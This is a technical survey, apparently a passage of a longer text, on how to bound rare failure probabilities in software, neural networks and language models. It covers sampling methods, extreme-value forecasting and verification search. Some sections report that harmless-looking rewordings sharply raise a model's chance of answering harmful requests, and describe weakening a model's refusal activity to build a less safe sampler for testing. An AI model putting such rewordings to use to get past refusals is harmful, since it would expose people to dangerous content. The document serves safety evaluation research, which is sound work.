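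In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) acknowledge that conservative inference about extremely reliable software needs partial priors that strongly influence the result, and that finding cases where such priors are justified remains important.

A convenient full prior can hide how much testing a prediction needs. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands are enough to predict with 99% probability that the next 46 will also be clean. If we keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000, the worst prior that fits them requires 46,861 clean demands for the same prediction. Most of the apparent reduction in testing came from the exact shape of the uniform prior, which an assessor would find hard to defend.

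The method is therefore useful mainly for making an assessor's assumptions explicit. Its results are conservative only for the stated belief, statistical model and claim. Zhao and colleagues warn that a worst-case prior for one claim, such as an upper bound on the failure rate, can give dangerously optimistic results for another, such as the average failure rate.

### Testing a task step by step

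Knowing how a failure happens can reduce the testing needed much further. Suppose a developer wants to rule out that an AI agent can complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. The harmful outcome here is the agent's success, so a clean run is one in which the agent fails.

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, divided such tasks into milestones that the agent must pass in order. For every milestone, they set up the situation an agent would face on reaching it and gave the agent ten tries from there. On "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all 40 runs.

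Such tests need few runs because the probabilities of passing each step multiply. If the agent has four steps to pass and one attempt at each, a one-in-a-million chance of completing the task could mean about a 1 in 32 chance at every step. If the chances at the four steps are independent, 24 runs at each step without a pass, or 96 in all, are enough to show with 95% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1 in a million. Showing the same thing by testing the whole task would take three million runs.

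The agent may get more than one chance, however. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that the value of a clean record then depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. They reanalysed the record of 40 clean runs to find how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, it could make 185 attempts if every failure sent it back to the start, but only 10 if it kept its progress.

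A rough calculation explains the difference. At that confidence level, the worst case to allow for is about an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone. If failures erase all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, which has a chance of about 6 in 100,000. Such a streak could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the total chance is at most 166 times as large, or just under 1%. Streaks can't actually begin at all of these places, because some attempts are used in streaks that fail later. A branch-and-bound computer search that accounts for this extends the limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts, and the chance of that already exceeds 1% with 11 attempts.

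Ruling out a rare failure takes more tests if the agent keeps its progress after failed attempts, and the gap widens as the agent gets more attempts. For a four-step task and a small risk limit, doubling the number of attempts requires about 19% more tests if failures erase all progress, about 41% more if a checkpoint saves progress halfway, and twice as many if failures erase nothing. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, a tester needs about 1,200 clean runs if failures erase all progress and 16 million if they erase nothing. An agent that can save its files and resume later is closer to the case where failures erase nothing, so a developer who assumes a full reset could greatly overstate the evidence for safety.

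### Why the steps may not multiply

The bounds in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* rest on several assumptions about deployment:

- The agent has to pass every milestone in order, with no shortcut or other route to the goal.
- A failure erases as much progress as the tester assumed.
- Every attempt counts towards the limit.
- Whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than it was in testing.

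The last is a strict form of the transport assumption, and the tests do not check it. A prepared state may differ from the state an agent reaches by its own work. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), who found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. An underestimate is the dangerous kind of error for a safety bound, because the real risk could then be above the supposed upper limit.

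Average success rates at each milestone are not enough to justify multiplying them, because a hidden cause can affect more than one milestone. In a two-milestone example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a chance event at the start of each campaign, such as the wording of the user's instructions, decides whether the agent will succeed at both milestones or neither. If the favourable wording occurs 1% of the time, separate tests will show a 1% success rate at each milestone. Multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both in two attempts, but the real chance is 1 in 100.

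The same kind of hidden cause would invalidate the four-milestone result. The 40 clean runs would then show only that the favourable event occurs in at most 8.8% of campaigns, and whenever it occurred the agent would finish in four attempts. This bound is no better than the one from 40 clean runs of the whole task.

Butler and Finelli describe this problem in aircraft software. Engineers had hoped to make software extremely reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were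 far more common than independence would predict. Although such experiments can refute independence, they can't confirm it at the failure rates that matter for aircraft.

A developer could look for shared causes by running campaigns from start to finish. These runs might reveal a strong dependence between milestones, but ruling out a one-in-a-million chance of completion with them alone would again take three million clean campaigns.

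## Do faster estimates of rare failures give sound bounds?

Faster estimates of rare failures usually don't give sound bounds. A tester who wants to measure a one-in-a-million failure rate without running millions of tests can make failures more common in a known way and correct for it afterwards. This can cut the number of runs by a factor of thousands. But the estimate reflects only the failures that the sampler reaches, so it may be far below the true rate without the results showing it. A sound upper bound also needs an argument that covers the cases the sampler didn't reach.

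### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester draws inputs from a distribution q that makes failures more common than they are under the real distribution p. Each failure then counts in proportion to how common its input is in reality compared with the test. After n runs on inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it didn't.

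Suppose a self-driving car meets a storm on 1 in 10,000 trips, crashes in 10% of storms and never otherwise, so it crashes on 1 in 100,000 trips. A tester who simulates 1,000 trips, half of them in storms, will see about 50 crashes. Storms are 5,000 times as common in the test as in reality, so each crash has a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated crash rate is 50/5,000 divided by 1,000, which is 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 14% of that rate. Seeing 50 crashes by direct sampling would take about five million trips.

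The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true rate. This holds for any q that gives some probability to every input that can fail.

### Why an unbiased estimate is not a bound

Suppose the car also crashes whenever low sun reflects off a wet road at a certain angle, which happens on 9 in 100,000 trips. The true crash rate is now 10 in 100,000. A tester who doesn't know about the glare runs the same 1,000 simulations. The 500 ordinary trips among them have only a 4.4% chance of including any glare.

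If 1,000 testers did this independently, about 956 would report roughly 1 in 100,000, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.2 in 100,000 by the usual formula. Nearly all of the other 44 would see one extra crash, on an ordinary trip. Ordinary trips are half as common in the test as in reality, so that crash has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 200 in 100,000. The estimates average out to the true rate, but most testers report a rate ten times too low.

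The same test supports a sound upper bound, but that bound has to allow for crashes of weight 2 that could have occurred but didn't. By the rule of three, 500 clean ordinary trips show only that at most about 6 in 1,000 such trips end in a crash. Direct sampling would have given a bound of 3 in 1,000 from 1,000 clean trips, so importance sampling loosens the sound bound here. It would tighten the bound only if the tester could prove that crashes never happen outside storms.

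A sound lower bound is easier to get. The estimate is never negative and its average is the true rate, so it can reach 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. If it did so more often, its average would exceed the true rate. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound on the crash rate, here about 1 in 2 million. The bound holds even if q misses some failures entirely, because missing them only lowers the average.

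Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that the usual checks can fail to reveal that a sampler has missed a region of failures. In their example, a system fails if a number drawn from a standard bell curve is too high or too low, and the sampler is centred on the upper limit. With limits of 5 and −4, the true failure rate is about 32 in a million, almost all of it from the low side. A sampler centred on 5 has about one chance in 10¹⁹ per run of going below −4, so the estimate is about 0.3 in a million, and any feasible amount of extra sampling makes it look more precise without correcting it. As the limits move outwards, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error calculated from the data very probably grows far more slowly.

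### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting*, a method from 1951, reaches a rare failure through a series of steps that are each fairly common. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks too large for formal verification. The tester needs a score for how close each run came to failing, such as the smallest gap between a simulated car and a pedestrian.

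1. Simulate 1,000 random trips and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. If the largest gap among these is 8 metres, the chance of coming within 8 metres is about 10%.
2. Copy the 100 trips until there are 1,000 again. Make a series of small random changes to each copy, undoing any change that takes the gap above 8 metres. A further accept-or-reject rule keeps the trips as varied as real trips with such small gaps would be.
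3. Keep the 100 copies with the smallest gaps, and repeat until at least 100 of the trips end in a collision.

The failure probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage. Six stages, each with a probability of 10%, give an estimate of one in a million. With ten changes per copy, this estimate takes about 51,000 simulations.

Webb and colleagues' procedure would run forever on a network that never fails, so they stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold, and report zero. Every collision is also a near miss, so the probability of a near miss is an upper bound on the probability of a collision. But the tester has only an estimate of the near-miss probability, and it may be too low. The running estimate is therefore not a guaranteed anytime upper bound, even though it only ever falls.

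Splitting can miss the glare, as importance sampling did. If none of the first 1,000 trips includes it, every later copy descends from some other kind of near miss. A small change in the sun's angle that stops short of full glare leaves the pedestrian plenty of room, so the procedure rejects the changes that would lead to the missing crashes. When no violation is found, Webb and colleagues accordingly describe their result as a statistical estimate.

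### Giving up accuracy for a valid upper bound

Arief and colleagues avoid missing a region of failures by estimating the probability of a larger set of inputs that is certain to contain every failure. Suppose a car's safety depends on how hard it is raining and how sharply the car ahead brakes, and that making either worse never turns a crash into a safe trip. One safe simulation then shows that the car is also safe whenever the rain is lighter and the braking gentler. All crashes must lie in the remaining region, which no simulation has shown to be safe. The probability of landing in this region is an upper bound on the crash rate, and further safe simulations can only shrink the region.

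The tester then estimates the region's probability by importance sampling. This is safer than before because the tester knows the region's exact shape and can build a sampler that covers all of it. The sampler combines several bell curves, each centred on a *dominating point*, the most likely point in one part of the region.

The cleared boxes leave a jagged boundary with many dominating points, which makes the sampling inefficient. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, then shift its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the cleared boxes. In a driving test, this reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. Because the network is made of ReLUs, an exact solver can find all of its dominating points. A poorly trained network makes the bound looser, but the bound is still valid.

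The resulting certificate limits underestimates only. For a chosen tolerance ε and error chance δ, the estimate falls below (1 − ε) times the true failure rate with a probability of at most δ. With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, dividing the estimate by 0.9 gives a 95% upper bound. The certificate requires the following:

- The tester knows which direction is "worse" for every input, all failures lie on that side, and making an input worse never turns a failure into a success. Arief and colleagues call this *orthogonal monotonicity*.
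- The inputs follow a known Gaussian distribution. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, set out the theory of dominating points for most distributions whose extremes are similarly rare.
- The learned region splits into parts that each have a dominating point, and the sampler includes all of these points.
- The tester can run the system on any chosen input and learn for certain whether it fails.

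The theorem also describes only how the required number of runs grows as failures get rarer. It doesn't give the number itself, so a tester still has to judge from the data whether the sample is large enough.

In a test with two failure regions, the true probability of failure was as low as 4 in 10²⁴ at one setting. The cross-entropy method, which improves its sampler in rounds, found only one region when restricted to a single bell curve. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its calculated relative error was mostly below 5%. Estimates from splitting were 30% to 40% too low. The certified upper and lower bounds contained the true value every time.

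In the driving test, one car followed another for a simulated minute. Checking whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million took 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with an estimated 3.7 months by direct sampling. However, Arief and colleagues describe this problem as only close to monotone, so the certificate doesn't strictly apply. A single exception is enough to invalidate the certificate. For example, if a car crashes only in light rain, one safe run in heavy rain will cause the method to wrongly classify light rain as safe.

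### Rare outputs in small language models

Prompts have no natural order from mild to extreme, so this certificate doesn't carry over to language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead measured how accurate uncertified estimates are. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight ways of generating random prompts token by token. The rare event was a particular token being the model's top choice for the next token. For each model and type of prompt, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to find the true probabilities, then chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

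Two of the methods use importance sampling and the model's gradients to search for prompts that make the target token more likely. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's final internal state on each prompt into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic samples that would produce the target token, and the method doesn't need to find any prompt that makes the token more likely.

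Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a measure that penalises underestimates more heavily. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. On the four-layer model, always guessing the best constant scored 2.62, the synthetic samples scored 2.16, and the better importance sampling method scored 1.48. A method that was always 11 times too high would also score about 1.48, and one that was always 36 times too high would score about 2.62.

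Even these scores make the methods look better than they are. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. A tester facing a new kind of failure wouldn't have known probabilities to fit the formula to.

More compute gives importance sampling more chances to find the missing prompts, but it helps the synthetic samples less. Their accuracy stopped improving while it was still worse than importance sampling's, because the two parts of the internal state aren't really independent and extra samples can't correct for that. The resulting error can make the estimate too high or too low.

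Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because searching for failures is sometimes hopeless. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, yet treating the hash as random would give an accurate estimate of the output's probability. Assuming randomness is reasonable for a well-studied hash function, but that assumption is in doubt for a trained network. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead applies multilevel splitting to a model's internal activity, because text is made of discrete tokens and is hard to change in small steps.

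### Sampling from a less safe version of a model

A larger model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had five models answer each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but when sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

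Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, taking q to be a less safe version of the same model. They make this version by weakening the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. For each harmful answer it gives, they calculate how likely the original model was to give the same answer, and weight the answer accordingly.

The best possible q would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the true probability of harm, so a single sample would be enough. But building this q requires already knowing that probability. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that training a model to approximate q is also a rare-event problem, because a failure with probability μ occurs on average only once per 1/μ ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues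 avoid this problem by building their less safe models from a separate collection of harmful and harmless requests.

With 1,000 samples per request, importance sampling gave estimates that generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 samples. Across the experiments, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. But the comparison left out requests for which the direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for probabilities much below 1 in 10,000.

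Some of the estimates are far below that. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, and a harmless-looking rewording raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. For the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero, and a different rewording raised it to 14%. Direct sampling supports the finding that wording matters. Among 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the share that produced a harmful answer within 100 samples rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewording.

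These estimates tend to be too low when the original model fails in ways that the less safe version rarely does. Angell and colleagues can mix the two models at every token, which guarantees that q could produce any answer the original could. But with an even mix, each token can double the weight, so a 100-token answer can have a weight as large as 2¹⁰⁰, which is too large to give a useful upper bound. Choosing between the two models at random once per answer would cap the weight at 2, but the sound upper bound would then be no better than with direct sampling, as in the storm example.

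More samples do reduce the random error for the kinds of failure that the less safe model readily produces. Nazeri and colleagues object that neither this method nor Wu and Hilton's guarantees accuracy, and they search the tree of possible answers for sound lower bounds instead. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and regularly moves its budget towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in failure, as in splitting.

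### Forecasting the worst prompt in deployment

A model may receive far more prompts in deployment than in testing, and most of the risk can come from a few of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how risky the worst deployment prompt will be. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p of a harmful answer, which is usually above zero even if no harmful answer has appeared. They then extrapolate from the ten prompts with the highest p.

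The extrapolation uses *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. In Jones and colleagues' version, −ln p for the riskiest prompts shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the made-up example below, the first two rows are test results and the last two are forecasts.

| Share of prompts at least this risky | −ln p | Probability of a harmful answer |
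|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with prompts that sought dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time, while a 95% upper bound may be too low at most 5% of the time. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the test prompts was too low 72% of the time.

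In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. Other sentences can give away the same information, so p understates the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. They then correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

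A larger test makes the forecasts more accurate, but it can't show that the pattern continues beyond the test. Suppose 1 in 50,000 prompts contains a phrase that always triggers a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including none of them, in which case its ten riskiest prompts carry no information about the phrase. The forecasts also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, and an attacker who adapts to the model would violate that assumption.

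The rule of three gives a sound bound without assuming that any pattern continues beyond the test, but the test and deployment prompts must come from the same distribution. If none of 1,000 random prompts has a probability of a harmful answer above some limit, then with 95% confidence at most 3 in 1,000 prompts exceed that limit. In a deployment with 90,000 prompts, that still allows about 270 prompts above the limit. The method of Jones and colleagues gives much more information about the worst prompt, but only if the pattern it assumes holds.

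### Counting safe answers before the first unsafe one

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical lower bound, for each new prompt, on the number of answers the model will generate up to and including the first unsafe one. For example, if every answer to a prompt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe answer is the 10,000th on average, but the chance that the first 1,053 are all safe is only 90%.

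Davidov and colleagues first train a separate model to predict this number from the prompt. They then take fresh prompts, decide how many answers to sample for each, and measure how often an unsafe answer arrives earlier than predicted. Finally, they lower the predictions until this happens for at most a share of prompts the user chooses, such as 10%. A prediction of 500 can be checked only on prompts that were assigned at least 500 samples. If a prompt had a 1 in 10 chance of being assigned that many, its result counts ten times.

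The guarantee holds however poor the predictions are, though poor predictions make the bounds less informative. It also allows the answers to one prompt to depend on each other. But the guaranteed share of prompts is somewhat lower than the chosen 90%. With N calibration prompts, a largest weight of γ and an error chance of δ, the theorem subtracts

√[(2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / N]

With γ = 10 and δ = 5%, this correction is about 8 percentage points for 100,000 prompts, which leaves a guarantee of 82%. For 1,000 prompts it is 78 points, which leaves only 12%. Extra compute can go towards more prompts, which shrink the correction, or more answers per prompt, which lower the weights and make it possible to check larger predictions.

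The guarantee holds on average over prompts, so even a full 90% guarantee would allow one prompt in ten to produce an unsafe answer earlier than its bound. It also requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. The tester must set each prompt's sampling budget without looking at the answers. Continuing to sample a prompt because its first answers looked suspicious would invalidate the guarantee.

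## Can a failure probability be bounded by search instead of sampling?

Search can bound a failure probability if the tester can calculate how likely each group of inputs or outputs is. The search proves some groups safe and others unsafe, then adds up the probabilities of each kind. The resulting bounds are certain, whereas a bound from sampling has some chance of being wrong. Rare failures aren't necessarily harder to bound this way than common ones. The method works for networks with a few inputs and for systems with a manageable number of states. For language models, it can prove lower bounds on risks far too small to detect by sampling, but so far its upper bounds are useful only for very short answers.

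### Branch and bound on probabilities

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, adapt the branch-and-bound loop to probabilities. (The paper also appeared as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*.) The bounds on the risk start at 0 and 1, and a single box contains all inputs. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

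1. Take the most probable undecided box.
2. Bound the network's safety margin over the box from below and above, with a method such as CROWN.
3. If the margin is positive throughout the box, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound on risk. If the margin is negative throughout, add the box's probability to the lower bound.
4. If neither holds, split the box in two.

The gap between the bounds is always the total probability of the undecided boxes.

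Suppose a system has one input, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and is unsafe whenever the input is below 0.3. If the bounds on each box are exact, the search proceeds as follows.

| Splits | Newly decided box | Bounds on the risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 is safe | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 is unsafe | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 to 0.5 is safe | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.125 |
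| 4 | 0.3125 to 0.375 is safe | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.28125 is unsafe | 0.28125 to 0.3125 | 0.03125 |

Neither bound can get looser, because a decided box stays decided. Progress is also steadier than in a worst-case search, because each decided box immediately tightens a bound.

The search also works well for rare failures. If the system were unsafe only for inputs below one ten-billionth, 30 splits would prove an upper bound of just under 1 in a billion. Sampling would take three billion runs without a failure to show the same bound with 95% confidence.

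More inputs make the search much slower. With one input, only one box at a time contains the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. With d inputs, the boundary is a surface that runs through many boxes, and halving the width of those boxes multiplies their number by about 2^(d−1). Halving the gap therefore takes about 16 times as many boxes with five inputs, and about 500 times as many with ten.

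Boetius and colleagues proved that the bounds are sound at every stage. They also proved that the bounds converge to the true probability if the search keeps splitting every input and the boundary itself has zero probability. Even then, the search may never prove that a risk is within a limit if the true risk equals that limit. In the example, where the true risk is 0.3, four splits prove that it is at most 0.32, but no number of splits proves that it is at most 0.3.

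### How fast the probability bounds tighten

Boetius and colleagues tested the algorithm on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs. The table shows their bounds on the share of inputs that violate one safety property, next to the exact share, which another tool computed on faster hardware.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact share (time taken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
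| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

Increasing the running time from one minute to one hour narrowed the gap by a factor of 2.6 for N₄,₃ and N₅,₈, and by a factor of 7.4 for N₄,₉. If halving the gap takes 16 times as long, running for 60 times as long should narrow it by a factor of about 2.8, which is close to the result for N₄,₃ and N₅,₈.

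A million random inputs would measure the share for N₄,₃ to within about 0.04 percentage points at 99.9% confidence, and a network this small can process them in seconds. Search gives bounds that are certain, but after an hour they are still 0.63 points apart. Search is therefore most attractive when the failure is too rare to sample, or when even a 0.1% chance of a false bound is unacceptable.

The algorithm is faster than earlier methods whose answers are also certain. It took an average of 21 seconds to solve each of 125 problems about the robustness of an ACAS Xu network, while an older tool took an average of 33 minutes for problems of this kind, on better hardware. Another benchmark tests whether small networks that predict income from census data favour one sex. The algorithm solved this problem in less than 30 minutes with up to seven input variables. With eight variables, which have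 2.4 billion possible combinations of values, it ran out of time after an hour. Making the network larger hardly affected the running time, but the larger networks also predicted no better, so their boundaries may have been just as simple.

No method is likely to be fast on every network, because calculating the share of unsafe inputs is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic formula. If a network encodes a formula with n variables, as in the 3-SAT example, the number of solutions is the unsafe share multiplied by 2ⁿ, the number of possible inputs. Boetius and colleagues note that this result doesn't determine which problems can be solved in practice.

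Splitting on ReLUs instead of inputs could help with larger inputs, as it does in worst-case verification, but the parts are then no longer boxes, so their probabilities are harder to calculate. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, replace the conditions that define each part with linear ones that are slightly too strict or slightly too loose, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the part's contribution to the total probability. They proved that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, and it outperformed earlier tools on problems with medium to large numbers of inputs. The calculation is easiest when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. For other distributions, they suggest numerical integration or random sampling, though sampling would bring back a chance of error.

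### Interval iteration for systems that run over time

The same accounting works for a system that acts step by step, if it is described by a *Markov model*, which lists the system's possible states and the probability of moving from each state to any other. Suppose a running machine fails with probability 0.0005 at each step, shuts down safely with probability 0.0005, and otherwise keeps running. The two endings are equally likely, so the true risk of failure is 0.5.

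A common way to compute such a risk is *value iteration*. It starts from 0 and repeatedly applies

new value = 0.0005 + 0.999 × old value

After n rounds, the value is the probability that the machine fails within n steps. This is a sound lower bound, and it rises towards the true risk of 0.5, but only by a tiny amount each round. A program that stops once a round changes the value by less than 0.001 will stop after the first round and report a risk of 0.0005, a thousandth of the true risk. A threshold of one in a million would work for this machine, but if failure and safe shutdown were both a thousand times less likely at each step, the program would again stop after the first round and report far too low a risk.

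*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that popular programs for checking these models had no sound stopping rule until about a decade earlier, so they could stop far from the true result.

*Interval iteration* fixes this by running a second calculation with the same formula, starting from 1. After n rounds, the second value is 1 minus the probability that the machine has shut down safely within n steps, so it is a sound upper bound. The gap between the two values is the probability that the machine is still running after n steps, which is 0.999ⁿ.

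| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.684 | 0.368 |
| 4,600 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.01 |

After one round, the gap between the bounds is 0.999, which shows that the calculation has barely begun. Reducing the gap to 0.01 takes about 4,600 rounds, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes tools that stop when the relative difference between the bounds is small enough, often one in a thousand or one in a million.

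Many models also include choices, such as those of an operator or an attacker. To cover the worst choices, the formula uses the option with the highest value in each state. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) calls the result an anytime algorithm with a guaranteed interval. For the two bounds to meet, it requires that the model have no loops, other than its final states, in which the system can stay forever. For example, suppose one option in a state is to wait there. The upper value of waiting is the state's own upper value, so it stays at 1 however many rounds the program runs, and the bound is sound but vacuous. The standard remedy is to find such loops beforehand and merge each one into a single state.

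The bounds hold for the real machine only if the model's probabilities are right, and engineers usually have to estimate those. Language models are an exception, because running one gives the exact probability of every possible next token.

### Searching the tree of possible answers

For a fixed prompt, the possible answers form a tree that starts with an empty answer and branches at every token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sure" 0.1% of the time, and the next token is then a forbidden word 20% of the time. Running the model twice, once for each token, is enough to calculate that 1 in 5,000 answers starts this way. A tester who samples answers would need 5,000 of them, on average, to see one.

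Nazeri and colleagues use such a search to prove lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer. They require a judge for which harm is irreversible, so that if a partial answer is harmful, all its continuations are too. When the search reaches a harmful partial answer, it can add the whole probability of that branch to the lower bound and stop exploring it. Separate branches contain different answers, so their probabilities add up without overlap. Further searching can find more harmful branches but never removes any, which means that the lower bound can only rise. (The program must take care to count each branch once. The published pseudocode for the final phase leaves out the step that removes a finished branch.)

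The tree is far too large to search in full, so the search order matters. Nazeri and colleagues first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers and find the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two groups. The search then favours partial answers that are probable and whose activity resembles the harmful group's. If this resemblance predicts harm poorly, the search finds less harm, but the bound is still sound.

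The experiments used three models with 3 to 14 billion weights and gave the search and ordinary sampling the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens. In most experiments, the judge only checked for certain words. In one setting, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million. Sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 5% with 95% confidence, more than 100,000 times the search's lower bound.

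Other lower bounds were too small to matter, including one of 8 in 10⁴⁰. The search can also do much worse than sampling when harmful answers are common. In one case, 8.6% of the sampled answers were harmful, which gave a 95% lower bound of 2.4%, while the search proved a lower bound of only 4 in a billion. A tester can run both methods and keep whichever lower bound is higher. This doesn't reduce the confidence level, because the bound from the search is never wrong.

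### Which sampler the bound describes

Nazeri and colleagues follow only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step. Whether the lower bound still holds for the full model depends on what happens to the probability of the other tokens.

A search that considers only the K most likely tokens at each step can miss harmful answers. If it keeps the model's original probabilities, it can only underestimate the probability of harm, so its lower bound holds for the full model. But some deployed systems use *top-K sampling*, which chooses only among the K most likely tokens and raises their probabilities so that they add up to 1. A search that uses the raised probabilities gives a lower bound for the top-K sampler, which may be too high to be a valid lower bound for the full model. For example, if the K most likely tokens have a total probability of 80% at each of 20 steps, the raised probability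 of a 20-token answer is about 87 times the original.

The paper does not specify whether the algorithm uses the model's original probabilities or the ones raised by top-K sampling. The bound holds for the top-K sampler in either case, because the original probabilities are never higher than the raised ones. It holds for the full model only if the algorithm uses the original probabilities. Temperature also changes the probabilities, so a bound proved at one temperature doesn't apply at another.

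### Why a useful upper bound is harder

Finding one harmful answer proves that the failure probability is above zero, but proving that it is at most 1 in 1,000 requires finding safe answers whose probabilities add up to at least 99.9%. Long answers make this impractical. Even if the most likely token has a probability of 90% at every step, the most likely 100-token answer has a probability of about 0.003%. The search would have to check at least 37,000 answers, and in practice far more, since all the others are less likely.

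Verifiers for small networks avoid this problem by proving a whole box of inputs safe at once. The tree search can't clear a whole branch this way, because a harmless partial answer can still become harmful later. If the judge only labels finished text, the search has to clear complete answers one at a time.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute both upper and lower bounds on the failure probability. Their search always extends the most likely unfinished answer. They proved that no other order can process every partial answer above a given probability in fewer runs of the model, where each run gives the probabilities for the next token. The search ignores very unlikely tokens but counts their probability as undecided, so the bounds hold for the full model at temperature 1.

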